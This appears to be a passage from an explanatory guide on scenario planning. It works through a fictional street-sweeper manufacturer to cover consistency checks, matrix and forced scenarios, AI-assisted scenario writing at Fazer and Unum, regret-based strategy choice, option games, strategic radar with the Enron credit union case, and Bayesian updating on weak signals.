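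The order of events matters too. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives an example loosely based on the 1973 oil crisis. A united cartel of oil producers imposes an embargo, then splits. Each event is possible when it happens, because the cartel is united just before both. But the embargo is still in force after the split, and a divided cartel could not enforce it. A team that checks only whether each step can follow the one before it will miss this kind of mistake.

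To check the stakeholders, the team goes back to its list from step 2 and asks whether anyone in the scenario is putting up with something they could change. In the all-good draft, the two larger rivals lose ground for ten years and apparently never cut their prices. In "Fewer rivals", the same two companies come to dominate the market, and city buyers who are paying more each year would probably complain to the competition authorities. The team can keep this scenario, but it must either explain why the authorities would not act or include what happens when they do.

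Teams can also do part of this work by computer. Seeve (2018) counts all possible scenarios, gives each pair of outcomes a consistency score, and looks for consistent scenarios that differ from one another. The sweeper company's 15 outcomes form 87 pairs that could appear in the same scenario, which a team could score in a day or so.

But a scenario can pass every one of these pairwise checks and still make no sense, so somebody also has to read it as a whole. Deep budget cuts can go with city crews, who would keep their old machines running. Deep cuts can also go with fast technological change if contractors buy the new machines, and fast change can go with city crews if budgets are healthy. When all three are combined, however, nobody is left to buy the new machines.

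### Choosing between the two methods

Forced scenarios give some protection against anchoring, because the team pushes all five uncertainties to an extreme before it compromises. They are still tied to the present in one way, since "good" and "bad" mean good and bad for the company's current strategy. With a matrix, the team has to consider both extremes of its two chosen uncertainties, whether or not those extremes suit its strategy, but it can easily leave the other three as they are today.

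This also affects the range the scenarios cover. The three scenarios above include every outcome for the dollar, concentration and technological change, and three of the five outcomes for budgets. The four cells of the matrix cover every combination of the two uncertainties on its axes, including a weak dollar with fast technological change, which was not in the forced scenarios. The matrix is the better choice if the company's future depends mainly on two uncertainties, and forced scenarios are better if four or five matter about equally.

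The matrix takes less effort at first, since a group can draw one in an hour, while forced scenarios require a mark for each outcome. But the matrix takes more work to finish because it produces four scenarios instead of three. With five uncertainties, each finished scenario contains ten pairs of outcomes to check, so the team has to check 40 pairs instead of 30 and write one more story.

Forced scenarios most often go wrong when the team regroups badly and produces a good future, a bad one and something in between. Managers then take the middle one as the forecast and ignore the others, so the company again plans for a single future. The team can guard against this by giving each scenario at least one outcome more extreme than anything in the other two. "Patched machines" has the deepest budget cuts of the three, so it cannot be an average of the others.

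A matrix can fail because some of its cells are too alike to be useful. The two slow-change cells might have memorable titles and different exchange rates, yet lead the company to the same choice on all five of its decisions. Serious Insights, a website for practitioners, proposes a test in which the team must find causes for each cell without using any cause twice. If it can't, the scenarios are too similar. This seems too strict for cells in the same column, which ought to share whatever is slowing the technology down. A fairer test would be to ask which of the five decisions would change from one cell to the next. If none would change between two cells, the team has only three distinct scenarios, or needs a different axis.

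### Other ways of building scenarios

Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* describes a common division of the field into three groups: the Shell tradition, which deals with plausible futures; the French *prospective* school, which deals with preferred futures; and methods based on probability, such as cross-impact analysis.

In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the probability of each event and how it would change if each of the other events occurred. A computer uses random numbers to decide which events happen, adjusts the probabilities of the rest, and repeats the process many times. The method accounts for connections between events, which a two-axis matrix mostly leaves out. But an expert's own estimates are often inconsistent. Suppose an expert gives a weak dollar a 40 per cent chance, and says that industry concentration has a 70 per cent chance of rising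 if the dollar is weak and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. The overall chance of a rise must then be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. If the same expert put it at 60 per cent, at least one of the figures is wrong.

The French futurist Michel Godet developed a program, SMIC, that adjusts such estimates until they are consistent with the laws of probability and then ranks the scenarios by how likely they are. Another of his programs, MORPHOL, starts with a full table of uncertainties and outcomes, like the sweeper company's, and removes the combinations the user marks as impossible. Both come from the school that is supposed to be about preferences, so the division Crawford relays is a rough guide at best. These programs can handle far more combinations than a workshop can, but they only list outcomes at the end of the period, and somebody still has to work out how the world would reach them.

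A team can also start from the end and work backwards. Bishop and colleagues describe how John Anderson of NASA asked engineers to imagine a one-day trip to Jupiter, which was impossible with any existing technology. The engineers worked out which technologies the trip would require, then which technologies those would require, until they reached research they could begin now. The sweeper company could start from a city that owns no sweepers in ten years' time and ask what must have happened. People who work backwards are less tied to the present. But almost any ending will seem reachable to someone determined to reach it, so the checks on outcomes and stakeholders matter even more.

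With causal-chain methods, a team works forwards from one event to the next. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, draws these chains as cascade diagrams. But it finds multiple causal pathways hard to tell well as stories, so it mainly describes the end state.

Abdelwahed and colleagues have written a program, Polyscene, that builds the chains of events automatically. They object that experts in a workshop consider only the factors they have time for, bring their own biases and cannot start again every time conditions change. With Polyscene, an analyst describes the actors, what each of them wants and which events are possible. The program then finds every outcome that a consistent chain of events can reach within a set number of steps. In a test with six countries, which form 15 pairs, there were 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. Starting from the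 situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program produced eight scenarios. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one scenario, and those five included all three pairs that went to war over the next five years.

Someone who picked five pairs at random would have included all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But some pairs of countries are plainly more hostile than others, so an informed newspaper reader would also have done much better than chance. Abdelwahed and colleagues also designed the test after the wars had begun, so they knew what the program ought to find. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

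### Generative AI at Fazer and Unum

Companies that use computers in scenario work today are more likely to use a chatbot than a program like Polyscene. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe how two companies combined generative AI with a method from the University of Oxford. The method starts from what they call the ghost scenario, the future that a company's present strategy assumes, which often nobody has written down. The team identifies a few of that scenario's assumptions and builds scenarios that contradict them.

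At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions. In March 2024, 20 senior staff spent two days on eight of them. Within two months of starting, the team had about six scenarios, some of which it later dropped. Fazer had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its own emissions. In one scenario, efforts to limit climate change failed and the crops Fazer depends on suffered badly. This led the company to look at where those crops might grow in future.

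Unum, an insurer that sells employee benefits in Britain, began work in January 2025 and needed scenarios by mid-March. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale. Each group arranged a chain of events that could lead to a particular outcome by 2040. The final set was the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed in how AI affects the demand for workers and how far the government intervenes. Unum's teams had worked out the chains of events before they settled on this set, although its two uncertainties and four scenarios look much like a two-by-two matrix.

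The companies used AI before and after these discussions. Unum's strategy team asked a language model for arguments for and against each assumption, with links to sources, then read those sources. After the workshop, the team used a model to turn the scenarios into stories about life in Britain in 2040, and made three-minute videos from them. Fazer used AI to make its 200- to 300-word descriptions more captivating and to list reasons why each future might not be plausible. It then had outside experts review the results.

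Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum. The estimates cover only the write-up, not the whole process, and neither company ran a comparison without AI. Ramirez's co-authors include a manager from each company. The saving is still plausible, because language models draft text quickly.

Both companies had people decide what the scenarios should be about, and at Unum people also worked out the chains of events. That seems wise, because stories from language models read smoothly but often fail to stay consistent, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note. A contradiction such as a weak dollar next to falling concentration is easy to spot in a list of outcomes, but an executive could miss it in a vivid page about life in 2040. A team that uses AI to write its narratives should therefore repeat the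 consistency checks on the finished text. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026), an overview of AI in computer simulation, also recommends that subject experts check AI-generated scenarios, although generating them this way can save a great deal of time.

There is little controlled evidence on AI-written scenarios. Chermack and colleagues received several papers on AI for their 2026 journal issue on scenario planning, but none of those they mention passed editing and review. Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, ran a blind test. She collected scenarios from 238 reports by public institutions, shortened each to about a sentence, and had three OpenAI models write similar sentences about Europe between 2030 and 2050. Then 42 experts in foresight, AI and language processing judged a sample of 20 without knowing where each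 came from.

Kozachek concluded that the experts could not tell human scenarios from machine-made ones. But they labelled the human scenarios as machine-made nearly twice as often as human-made, and usually mistook the sentences by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for human work. Perhaps condensing a report into a single sentence makes it sound mechanical, even when a person wrote it.

The models' answers also barely changed with the date. When asked about ecology in Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence about renewable hydrogen three times. GPT-4 changed a few words, calling hydrogen "mainstream" in 2030, "vital" in 2040 and "integral" in 2050. A planner would expect more change over 20 years. Much more capable models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

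The larger limitation is that Kozachek tested whether single sentences sounded human. A single sentence has no chain of events to check and no decision to inform. To find out whether AI helps, a researcher could give two groups of teams the same list of trends and uncertainties and let only one group use a language model. Judges who did not know which teams had used it could then count the contradictions in the finished scenarios and the decisions that each set of scenarios would change.

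## From draft scenarios to a decision

The sweeper company has three draft scenarios: "Fewer rivals", "Imports return" and "Patched machines". In steps 7 to 10 the team turns them into decision scenarios. The company's figures, findings and payoffs below are invented for illustration.

### Step 7: how people would act in each scenario

In step 6 the team looked for stakeholders who were tolerating something they could change. Now it writes up each draft as a learning scenario and asks what those stakeholders would do instead and how that would change the story.

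Wright, Cairns and Goodwin, in *Teaching scenario planning*, sort stakeholders by their power and their interest in the outcome. Their students wrote scenarios about health and education in sub-Saharan Africa, and at first treated children as a major influence on events. When they discussed power and interest separately, they saw that children had a great deal at stake but almost no power. Powerful people who are not yet interested also deserve attention, because something in the scenario may make them interested. So do interested people without power, who may look for a powerful ally.

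Both kinds appear in "Patched machines", where contractors run old sweepers for as long as they can and the machines raise more dust every year. Residents with asthma care about the dust but have little influence over it. The mayor could intervene but leaves sweeping to the public works department. After two bad summers the residents might persuade the mayor to act, and the city would then require newer machines in its contracts. The scenario would last perhaps five years instead of ten.

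In *A decision-analysis-based framework for analyzing stakeholder behaviour in scenario planning*, Cairns, Goodwin and Wright (2015) propose that the team go beyond listing winners and losers and set out what each group wants, how much power it has and what it could do in each scenario. They illustrate this with the international business of ship disposal. Managers have to guess at the aims of people who aren't in the room, but Cairns and colleagues point out that analysts preparing for negotiations have worked out the other side's aims without asking, even when the other side may have tried to hide them.

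Managers could also act the parts. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, cite a 2002 study by Kesten Green where students who role-played the parties to six conflicts forecast the outcomes accurately. This is stronger support for role-playing a single dispute, such as the one between residents and the mayor, than for role-playing a whole market over ten years.

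### Step 8: research

The learning scenarios raise questions, some of which already have answers. "Patched machines" depends on whether the stricter dust limits apply to sweepers already in use or only to new ones. If they apply to both, contractors can't keep the old machines running and the scenario can't happen. A lawyer could answer this in an afternoon. "Fewer rivals" depends on whether European manufacturers would leave America when the dollar fell or build factories there, and an industry journalist may know their plans. Research can't tell the team what city budgets will be in year eight, because nobody knows yet.

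Wright and colleagues warn that teams tend to accept whatever they find, especially online, without asking who wrote it and what the writer stood to gain. A manufacturer's brochure for electric sweepers, for example, may understate their running costs. They also recommend inviting "remarkable people", the scenario planners' term for outsiders who challenge the team's assumptions rather than add detail to them. Such a guest may persuade the team that something it listed as uncertain is already settled, or that a trend it took for granted is uncertain.

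Practitioners believe that research between workshops improves the scenarios, but Wright and Goodwin found no empirical evidence either way. A team with a small budget should therefore start with questions whose answers could change one of its five decisions.

### Step 9: putting numbers on what the team understands

Some relationships are clear enough to calculate, such as how the lifespan of sweepers affects the number a city must replace each year, but the mayor's reaction to complaints is not. For the financial side, Schoemaker's *When and how to use scenario planning* suggests using Monte Carlo simulation to connect scenarios with the evaluation of a project "after appropriate translations", which means the team has to turn a story into ranges of numbers.

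Suppose the managers have dropped the idea of a second plant and are considering a $17 million expansion of the existing one. In a future of steady growth, they expect to sell 100 extra sweepers a year at a profit of $60,000 each, or $6 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, ten years of that profit are worth about $37 million in today's money (6.14 times one year's profit). Subtracting the cost of the expansion leaves a payoff of about $20 million.

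Both estimates could be wrong. The sales manager is 80 per cent sure that extra sales will be between 70 and 130 sweepers, and the finance manager is 80 per cent sure that the profit on each will be between $45,000 and $75,000. A computer turns each range into a bell curve. It then draws one value at random from each curve and calculates the payoff, and does this 10,000 times. The average payoff is still about $20 million, but the expansion loses money in roughly one run in 40.

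That result depends on the accuracy of the two ranges. If both managers were overconfident and their ranges should have been twice as wide, the expansion would lose money in about one run in five. The program also draws the two values independently, but a price war would reduce sales and profit margins together, so large losses are more likely than in the simulation.

The team should run the simulation separately for each scenario. If cities slash their budgets, the company might sell only 11 extra sweepers a year at a profit of $30,000 each, and the expansion would lose about $15 million. A single simulation covering all the scenarios would mix these results with the good ones, and managers could not see which conditions caused the losses.

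### Step 10: the final scenarios, and when to stop

The team now goes back over the earlier steps with what it has learned. Suppose it finds that two European manufacturers have already leased factory space in Ohio. A weak dollar would not drive them out, so "Fewer rivals" has to go. The dust limits turn out to cover only new machines, so "Patched machines" survives, with the mayors stepping in towards the end. After regrouping the outcomes, the team settles on three decision scenarios:

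- **Gradual adjustment:** city budgets rise a little, the dollar is stable and sweepers change slowly.
- **High turbulence:** the dollar swings, European firms bring in small electric machines, and cities keep changing their minds about contractors.
- **Tough times:** cities cut their budgets deeply, and contractors keep old machines running.

Schoemaker's 1995 article offers four tests of whether scenarios are ready or need more revision. They should address the concerns of the managers who will use them, be internally consistent, describe futures that differ in kind, and describe conditions that could last for some time. A six-month price war would fail the last test because it would end before the company could adapt.

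Wright and colleagues report another stopping rule, which Lawrence Phillips proposed for decision models in 1984. If the people who own the problem feel uneasy about the model's results, either the model or their intuition is wrong, and they should find out which. They can stop when working on the model gives them no new intuitions about the problem. The rule is practical, but a complacent team will feel no unease and stop too early, so an outsider should read the scenarios before the team disbands.

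### Testing the strategies

The company can increase its capacity by expanding the American plant at once, buying finished sweepers from a manufacturer overseas, or expanding the plant in stages. The table gives the payoff of each option in $ million, again with invented figures.

| Strategy | Gradual adjustment | High turbulence | Tough times | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the US plant | 20 | 2 | −15 | 20 |
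| Source overseas | 6 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Expand in stages | 14 | 6 | −3 | 8 |

Regret is the gap between what a strategy earns in a scenario and what the best strategy would have earned there. The best payoffs in the three scenarios are 20, 7 and 5. Expanding the plant at once therefore has regrets of 0, 5 and 20. The regrets are 14, 0 and 0 for overseas sourcing, and 6, 1 and 8 for staging. A manager who wants to minimise the largest regret will choose staging.

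Other reasonable managers will choose differently. A manager who gives the scenarios equal weight will choose overseas sourcing, which averages 6.0, compared with 5.7 for staging and 2.3 for the full expansion. Overseas sourcing also has the best worst case. But a manager who gives gradual adjustment a weight of 0.7, high turbulence 0.2 and tough times 0.1 will choose the full expansion, which then averages 12.9, compared with 10.7 for staging and 6.1 for overseas sourcing.

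Managers can look at the same scenarios and payoffs and still choose differently, because the choice also depends on how seriously they take each future and how large a loss the company can bear. If a loss of $15 million would bankrupt the company, it should not expand the plant all at once, however likely gradual adjustment seems.

Scenario planners dispute whether scenarios should be weighted, but managers who do weight them don't need to agree on exact figures. Suppose they give gradual adjustment some weight and split the rest equally between the other two scenarios. Overseas sourcing is best if that weight is below 36 per cent, staging between 36 and 57 per cent, and the full expansion above 57 per cent. Two managers who put the weight at 60 and 80 per cent would both choose the full expansion, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement.

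The weights also put a limit on what further research is worth. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a manager who knew which scenario was coming would earn an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = $15.9 million. Without that knowledge, the best choice earns an average of $12.9 million. Knowing the scenario in advance would therefore be worth $3 million, and a consultant's report is worth much less.

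Minimising regret avoids the need for weights, but adding an option the company would reject can change which strategy it chooses. Suppose it considers renting repaired sweepers to contractors, which would earn $12 million in tough times, earn nothing in high turbulence, and lose $5 million in gradual adjustment. The largest regret of renting is $25 million, so the company wouldn't choose it by this rule. But renting raises the best payoff in tough times from $5 million to $12 million, which increases the largest regret of staging from $8 million to $15 million. The largest regret of overseas sourcing stays at $14 million, so the company would now choose it instead of staging.

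### Robust, contingent and flexible strategies

A robust strategy gives acceptable results in every scenario. Overseas sourcing is robust, since it earns between $5 million and $7 million whatever happens. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Schoemaker and Phadnis advise companies to commit firmly to "no regret" moves, which make sense in every scenario. They use "regret" more loosely than it is used in the table, where overseas sourcing has a regret of 14 if growth is steady. Training dealers to repair any make of sweeper might be a better example of a "no regret" move, since it would help sell new machines in good times and bring in repair work in bad ones.

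With a contingent strategy, the company decides now what it will do if a particular scenario occurs. It might plan to add a second shift if orders rise by 20 per cent, or sign a contract that lets it sell spare capacity to another manufacturer if they fall. The plan costs little until the company needs it, but managers must recognise when to use it and be willing to act.

A flexible strategy requires some investment now and leaves the larger commitment for later. Staging is flexible because the company builds the first part of the expansion and then waits to see how the market develops. Compared with the full expansion, staging costs the company $6 million in the gradual adjustment scenario and saves it $12 million in the tough times scenario. Schoemaker and Phadnis compare such strategies to the rules that keep twin-engine airliners within reach of an airport in case an engine fails, even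 though the planes have to give up the shortest route.

A finance department that considers only the most likely future will see the cost of flexibility but not the benefit. If it forecast gradual adjustment, it would compare $20 million with $14 million and reject staging. Scenarios can change such judgements. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that using scenarios moved a group of senior transport experts towards staged projects. Some investments can't be divided, however. A company that wants a semiconductor factory can't start by building half of one, so it has to risk more than $10 billion, and scenarios can only help it understand that risk more clearly.

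Around 2011, the chemical producer Alchemy used four scenarios to test its supply chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific. Supply chain leaders from 18 business units took part, and the work covered 13 countries. The company gave priority to initiatives that could succeed in several scenarios. By mid-2014, those that suited most of the scenarios had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending those that suited only one. This shows that the scenarios influenced what Alchemy did, but not that it chose well, because initiatives with priority usually get more money and attention, which would help even poor ones advance.

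Wright and Goodwin think no set of scenarios covers every possible surprise, so they would check whether the company can scale each option up or down later, whether the option diversifies the company's technology, production or customers, and whether the company can insure against the worst losses. They also argue that a firm should be in the business of face-to-face communication rather than the airline or video-conferencing business. This seems much too broad, because an airline knows how to run aircraft but is not obviously better placed than anyone else to write conferencing software.

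### When profit is not the only objective

The payoff table covers only money, but the sweeper company also cares about jobs at its American plant, delivery times and its reputation with cities. With three strategies, four objectives and three scenarios, managers have 36 results to judge. They then have to weigh the objectives against one another and compare the totals across scenarios.

Wright and colleagues explain that people are bad at comparing options across several objectives without help. A common shortcut is to pick the option that does best on the most important objective and ignore the other objectives. Another is to eliminate any option that falls short on one objective, however good it is on the others. Goodwin and Wright (2001), in *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning*, call the evaluation of strategies an underdeveloped part of scenario planning and warn that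 managers who evaluate strategies informally may choose an inferior one.

They propose decision analysis, in which managers break the problem into small judgements and combine them by a fixed rule. For simplicity, this example uses only the tough times scenario and two criteria, profit and American jobs. On a profit scale where a loss of $15 million scores 0 and a gain of $20 million scores 100, overseas sourcing scores 57 and staging 34. On jobs, suppose managers give overseas sourcing 0 and staging 60. If profit carries 70 per cent of the weight and jobs 30 per cent, overseas sourcing scores 0.7 × 57 + 0.3 × 0 = 40 overall and staging scores 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 60 = 42.

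A manager who looked only at profit would have chosen overseas sourcing. So would one who gave jobs a weight of 20 per cent, since the totals would then be 46 and 39. The managers repeat the calculation for the other scenarios to see where each strategy is strong or weak. This gives them a written record of their reasons, which colleagues can challenge one number at a time.

*Combining scenario planning and multi-criteria decision analysis in practice* (2006) describes the underlying theory as mathematically simple, but the judgements are harder. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the process takes time, that some managers dislike putting numbers on qualities such as reputation, and that many find the weights difficult. Adding up weighted scores also assumes that the objectives don't interact. If losing American jobs would also mean losing the company's city contracts, jobs and profit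 are not separate, and the simple sum will be wrong.

*Extending the use of scenario planning and MCDA* argues for testing options against more scenarios and a wider range of them. This would reduce the risk of missing an important future, but using ten scenarios instead of three would raise the number of judgements from 36 to 120. Cairns and colleagues prefer simple models because managers who find a model too demanding will go back to unaided judgement.

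Wright and colleagues want the scenarios done before the decision analysis, because decision analysis compares options that somebody has already thought of. Wright and Goodwin (1999) argue that it is unlikely to make managers question their view of the future. If the company had started with it, the managers might have scored the second plant carefully and never considered overseas sourcing.

There is some evidence that the combination changes how people work. Cairns and colleagues report that when Ram and Montibeller used it on three problems in Trinidad and Tobago, it encouraged participants to gather more information about their options and consider whether they could improve them. This does not show whether they made better decisions.

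### When rivals react

The payoff table also leaves out how competitors might react to the company's choice. If the company expands in stages, its largest rival may build a bigger plant first and win the orders that the second stage was meant to fill. Suppose this would cut the payoff of staging in the gradual adjustment scenario from 14 to 5. If the rival's plant did not affect overseas sourcing, staging would then earn less than overseas sourcing in all three scenarios (5, 6 and −3, against 6, 7 and 5). Staging would no longer be worth considering, even though it had the smallest regret in the original table.

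The full expansion might have the opposite effect. A rival that sees the company building a large plant may decide that the market has no room for another, and the company would then keep its $20 million. Staying flexible lets the company wait for information, but it gives up the chance to change what others do by committing early.

Smit and Moraitis (2026), in *From Narratives to Valuation*, combine scenarios with methods for valuing both. They call the combination "option games". Real options analysis estimates the value of being able to wait, expand or withdraw. Game theory identifies each competitor's best move, given what the others are likely to do. After opening steps much like Schoemaker's, the analyst solves the game and stress-tests the assumptions.

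They argue, as Chermack and colleagues summarise it, that each tool is inadequate on its own. Scenarios often lack the numbers a company needs to decide how much to bid or when to invest. Cash-flow models usually reduce the future to one projection, or to a best, middle and worst case, and often ignore competitors. Option and game-theory models put a value on flexibility and account for rivals, but most executives find them too abstract to use.

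Smit and Moraitis apply the method to an airport that expands in stages under uncertain demand and environmental limits, and to a mining company's acquisitions. Smit's earlier *Infrastructure Investment as a Real Options Game* found that European airports capture more value when regulations restrict their growth less, because they can make better use of their options to expand. Before the sweeper company pays for a first stage, it should check whether the town might refuse permission for the second, because that risk would make the option to expand worth much less than it looks.

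Smit and Trigeorgis (2009), in *Valuing infrastructure investment*, also asked when such an asset is worth more than its expected cash flows, and pointed out that many infrastructure investments give a firm a platform for later growth. This benefit is real, but it can also be used to justify overpaying. A manager who claims that an acquisition has "strategic value" should be able to name the later investments it makes possible and the conditions under which the company would make them.

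Option games require more information than the other methods. The sweeper company would need to estimate its rivals' costs, their expected earnings from each move, and whether they would believe its announcements. That is feasible when there are two or three large competitors, and Smit and Moraitis recommend the method for industries like this, such as semiconductors, mining and AI infrastructure. It would not work for predicting what hundreds of city councils will do. The airport and mining cases show how the calculations work, but they don't test whether companies that use option games invest better than companies that use only a payoff table.

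## Watching for weak signals with a strategic radar

The sweeper company's three decision scenarios cover ten years, but the team based them on what it knew one spring. Within two years the dollar may swing, a rival may go bankrupt, or a trend that everyone agreed on may reverse. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, point out that an organisation's knowledge is valid only for a time, so its plans can stop matching the world around it. The company also needs to keep watching because, if it expands its plant in stages, the right time to build the second stage depends on which scenario is unfolding.

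A weak signal is an early, ambiguous piece of evidence that one scenario may be unfolding. A strategic radar is an organised system for collecting weak signals and relating them to scenarios. *Integrating organizational networks, weak signals, strategic radars and scenario planning* (Schoemaker, Day and Snyder, 2013) presents it as a way to spot useful signals without being overwhelmed by data. According to a summary by Future Screening (2014), a foresight website, a complete radar has three functions: giving regular updates on forces chosen in advance, assessing the company's strategy in light of those updates, and searching for signals nobody had listed.

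### Setting up the radar

George Day, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, had earlier worked with Schoemaker on what they call peripheral vision, the ability to notice changes outside a company's main focus. Bengston (2013), in *Horizon Scanning for Environmental Foresight*, describes the five stages of their process: decide how widely to look, scan, interpret what turns up, act on it or investigate further, and adjust.

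A company that already has scenarios can start by choosing indicators for each one. A good indicator is likely to appear if one scenario is unfolding and unlikely to appear otherwise. Newspaper articles about city debt fail this test because they appear every year. The sweeper company might choose these, among others:

| Scenario | Early indicator | Who would notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual adjustment | Large cities replace their sweepers on schedule | Sales staff |
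| High turbulence | European manufacturers sign up American dealers | The company's own dealers |
| Tough times | Orders for repair parts rise while orders for new machines fall | The parts department |

Schoemaker and Phadnis, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommend tracking leading indicators such as jobless claims or new patent filings. They think private indicators may be better than public ones, because everyone else can use the public ones too. The parts department's order book, for example, is private, and it may show that cities are short of money months before they publish their budgets.

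Next, a company has to collect signals. It can hire consultants, employ a full-time team, or have a small core team work with many part-time scanners. According to Bengston, Day and Schoemaker are among those who argue that scanning works better when many people take part, and they warn that full-time teams can become isolated from decision-makers. The sweeper company's scanners could include dealers, mechanics and a retired city budget officer. Each would fill in a short form giving the signal, its source, the date and why it might matter.

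The core team then rates each signal by how reliable its source is and how much better the signal fits one scenario than the others. It displays the results in a column for each scenario, with an extra column for signals that fit none. Finally, the managers agree on what would trigger action and who would take it.

Companies often neglect this last step. At a conference on peripheral vision reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the management professor Sidney Winter described how some moth species hear only the sonar of bats. The sound sets off a dive that may save the moth's life. Companies, by contrast, tend to find it easy to collect data but hard to connect it to somebody who can act, so they gather a great deal of information and do little with it.

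### A radar at the Defense Logistics Agency

The 2013 paper includes a brief case study of a radar at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces with goods other than weapons. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, the agency collected about 20 signals in each of five categories. Once a quarter, 15 experts rated each signal's relevance, then debated the 20 to 30 most relevant with managers. Online dashboards alerted leaders when a decision needed revising.

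The agency noticed that companies were slowing their adoption of radio tags for tracking goods, and Schoemaker and Phadnis say this let it adjust its logistics strategy sooner. They don't say how much sooner, or what the agency would have noticed without the radar. Schoemaker and colleagues present the case as an illustration and report no measured outcome in their abstract. The experts' ratings show only which signals they considered relevant. An agency that reviews up to 400 signals a year would probably find a useful one now and then even if its experts chose badly. To learn more, it could have counted how many of the signals it selected proved unimportant and how many important changes it missed.

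### The credit union and Enron

The best-known success story in this literature concerns Enron Federal Credit Union, a savings and loan cooperative for employees of the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001. At the Wharton conference, Day and Schoemaker said the credit union had picked up warning signals and diversified in time to survive. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016) retells the story from Schoemaker and Day's 2009 article on weak signals. In that version, managers considered scenarios in which the credit union could not rely on Enron for growth, and reduced its dependence before the collapse.

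Trade reports from the time contradict this. In January 2002, BenefitsPRO's *Despite Bankruptcy Filing Mire of Enron Corp Services to Members of Enron* (2002) still described it as a single-sponsor credit union, meaning that one employer supplied all its members. In an interview that April for CU Times' *Former Enron FCU CEO Urges Single Sponsor CUs to Take Heed* (2002), its chief executive, Jack McAdoo, said the credit union had discussed admitting employees of other companies but decided against it because Enron was growing so quickly. Its managers had written four scenarios, including one in which the sponsor disappeared, but they considered that one the least likely and made only preliminary plans for it.

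When Enron failed, worried members queued for five days to withdraw their money. The credit union lost about a third of its deposits within weeks, and its assets fell from more than $90 million to $53 million in less than five months. It changed its name, left Enron's building and opened its membership to others only after these losses. McAdoo also said that nobody really knew what was happening at Enron until it was too late, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that his credit union picked up the warning signals.

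He did think the scenario had helped. Because of it, the managers knew at once that they needed a new name, a new location and new groups of members. That benefit is real, but much smaller than the one in the usual story. The case shows that a scenario can be useful even when managers consider it unlikely and barely prepare for it. But it can't show that scenarios saved the credit union, because a federal fund insured its deposits, a network of shared branches kept serving its members, and its senior staff stayed. No one seems to have counted the credit unions that lost a sponsor and survived without scenarios, or those that wrote scenarios and failed. Phadnis and his co-authors themselves call such examples anecdotal.

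The credit union had the right scenario but apparently no trigger. It could have planned to seek other employers if Enron's share price halved from its peak of about $90 in August 2000. The price had fallen that far by the summer of 2001, months before the bankruptcy. But many companies' shares halved around that time, and most of the companies survived. Managers therefore need to know how much a signal like this should change their minds.

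### Updating on a signal

Suppose the sweeper company gives "tough times" a 20 per cent chance. Orders for repair parts then rise while orders for new machines fall. The team estimates that this signal has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if tough times are coming and 15 per cent if they are not.

Imagine 100 companies in the same position. Tough times are coming for 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 see the signal. Of the other 80, another 12 see it too. Half of the 24 companies that see the signal are therefore heading for tough times, so the new probability is 50 per cent. The same calculation in symbols is known as Bayes' rule:

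P(tough times | signal) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 0.5

The new probability of tough times depends heavily on how often the signal appears when nothing is wrong. It would be only 33 per cent if that figure were 30 per cent instead of 15, and 75 per cent if it were 5 per cent. The team can check its estimate by counting how often the pattern appeared in its order records during normal years. If the signal doesn't appear, the team should lower the probability of tough times to about 11 per cent.

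A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. A dealer's complaint that nobody is buying new sweepers is not an independent signal, because it describes the same fall in orders that the company has already counted.

The company's payoff table shows whether raising the chance of tough times from 20 to 50 per cent changes the best option. Suppose the company considers gradual adjustment three times as likely as high turbulence, and the signal doesn't change that ratio. Expanding the plant at once then has the best average payoff if the chance of tough times is below 23 per cent. Staging the expansion is best between 23 and 42 per cent, and overseas sourcing is best above that. A single signal has therefore moved the company from its boldest option to its most cautious one. A signal that raised the chance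 only to 22 per cent would not have changed the choice.

People don't naturally update this way. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people two equally likely possibilities and one signal favouring one of them. The signals had 16 levels of accuracy. When a signal was right less than 60 per cent of the time, people adjusted their beliefs too much, and they treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When it was right more than two-thirds of the time, they adjusted too little. The change from overreaction to underreaction came at about 64 per cent. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 5 million sports-betting transactions and in the prices of stock-index options.

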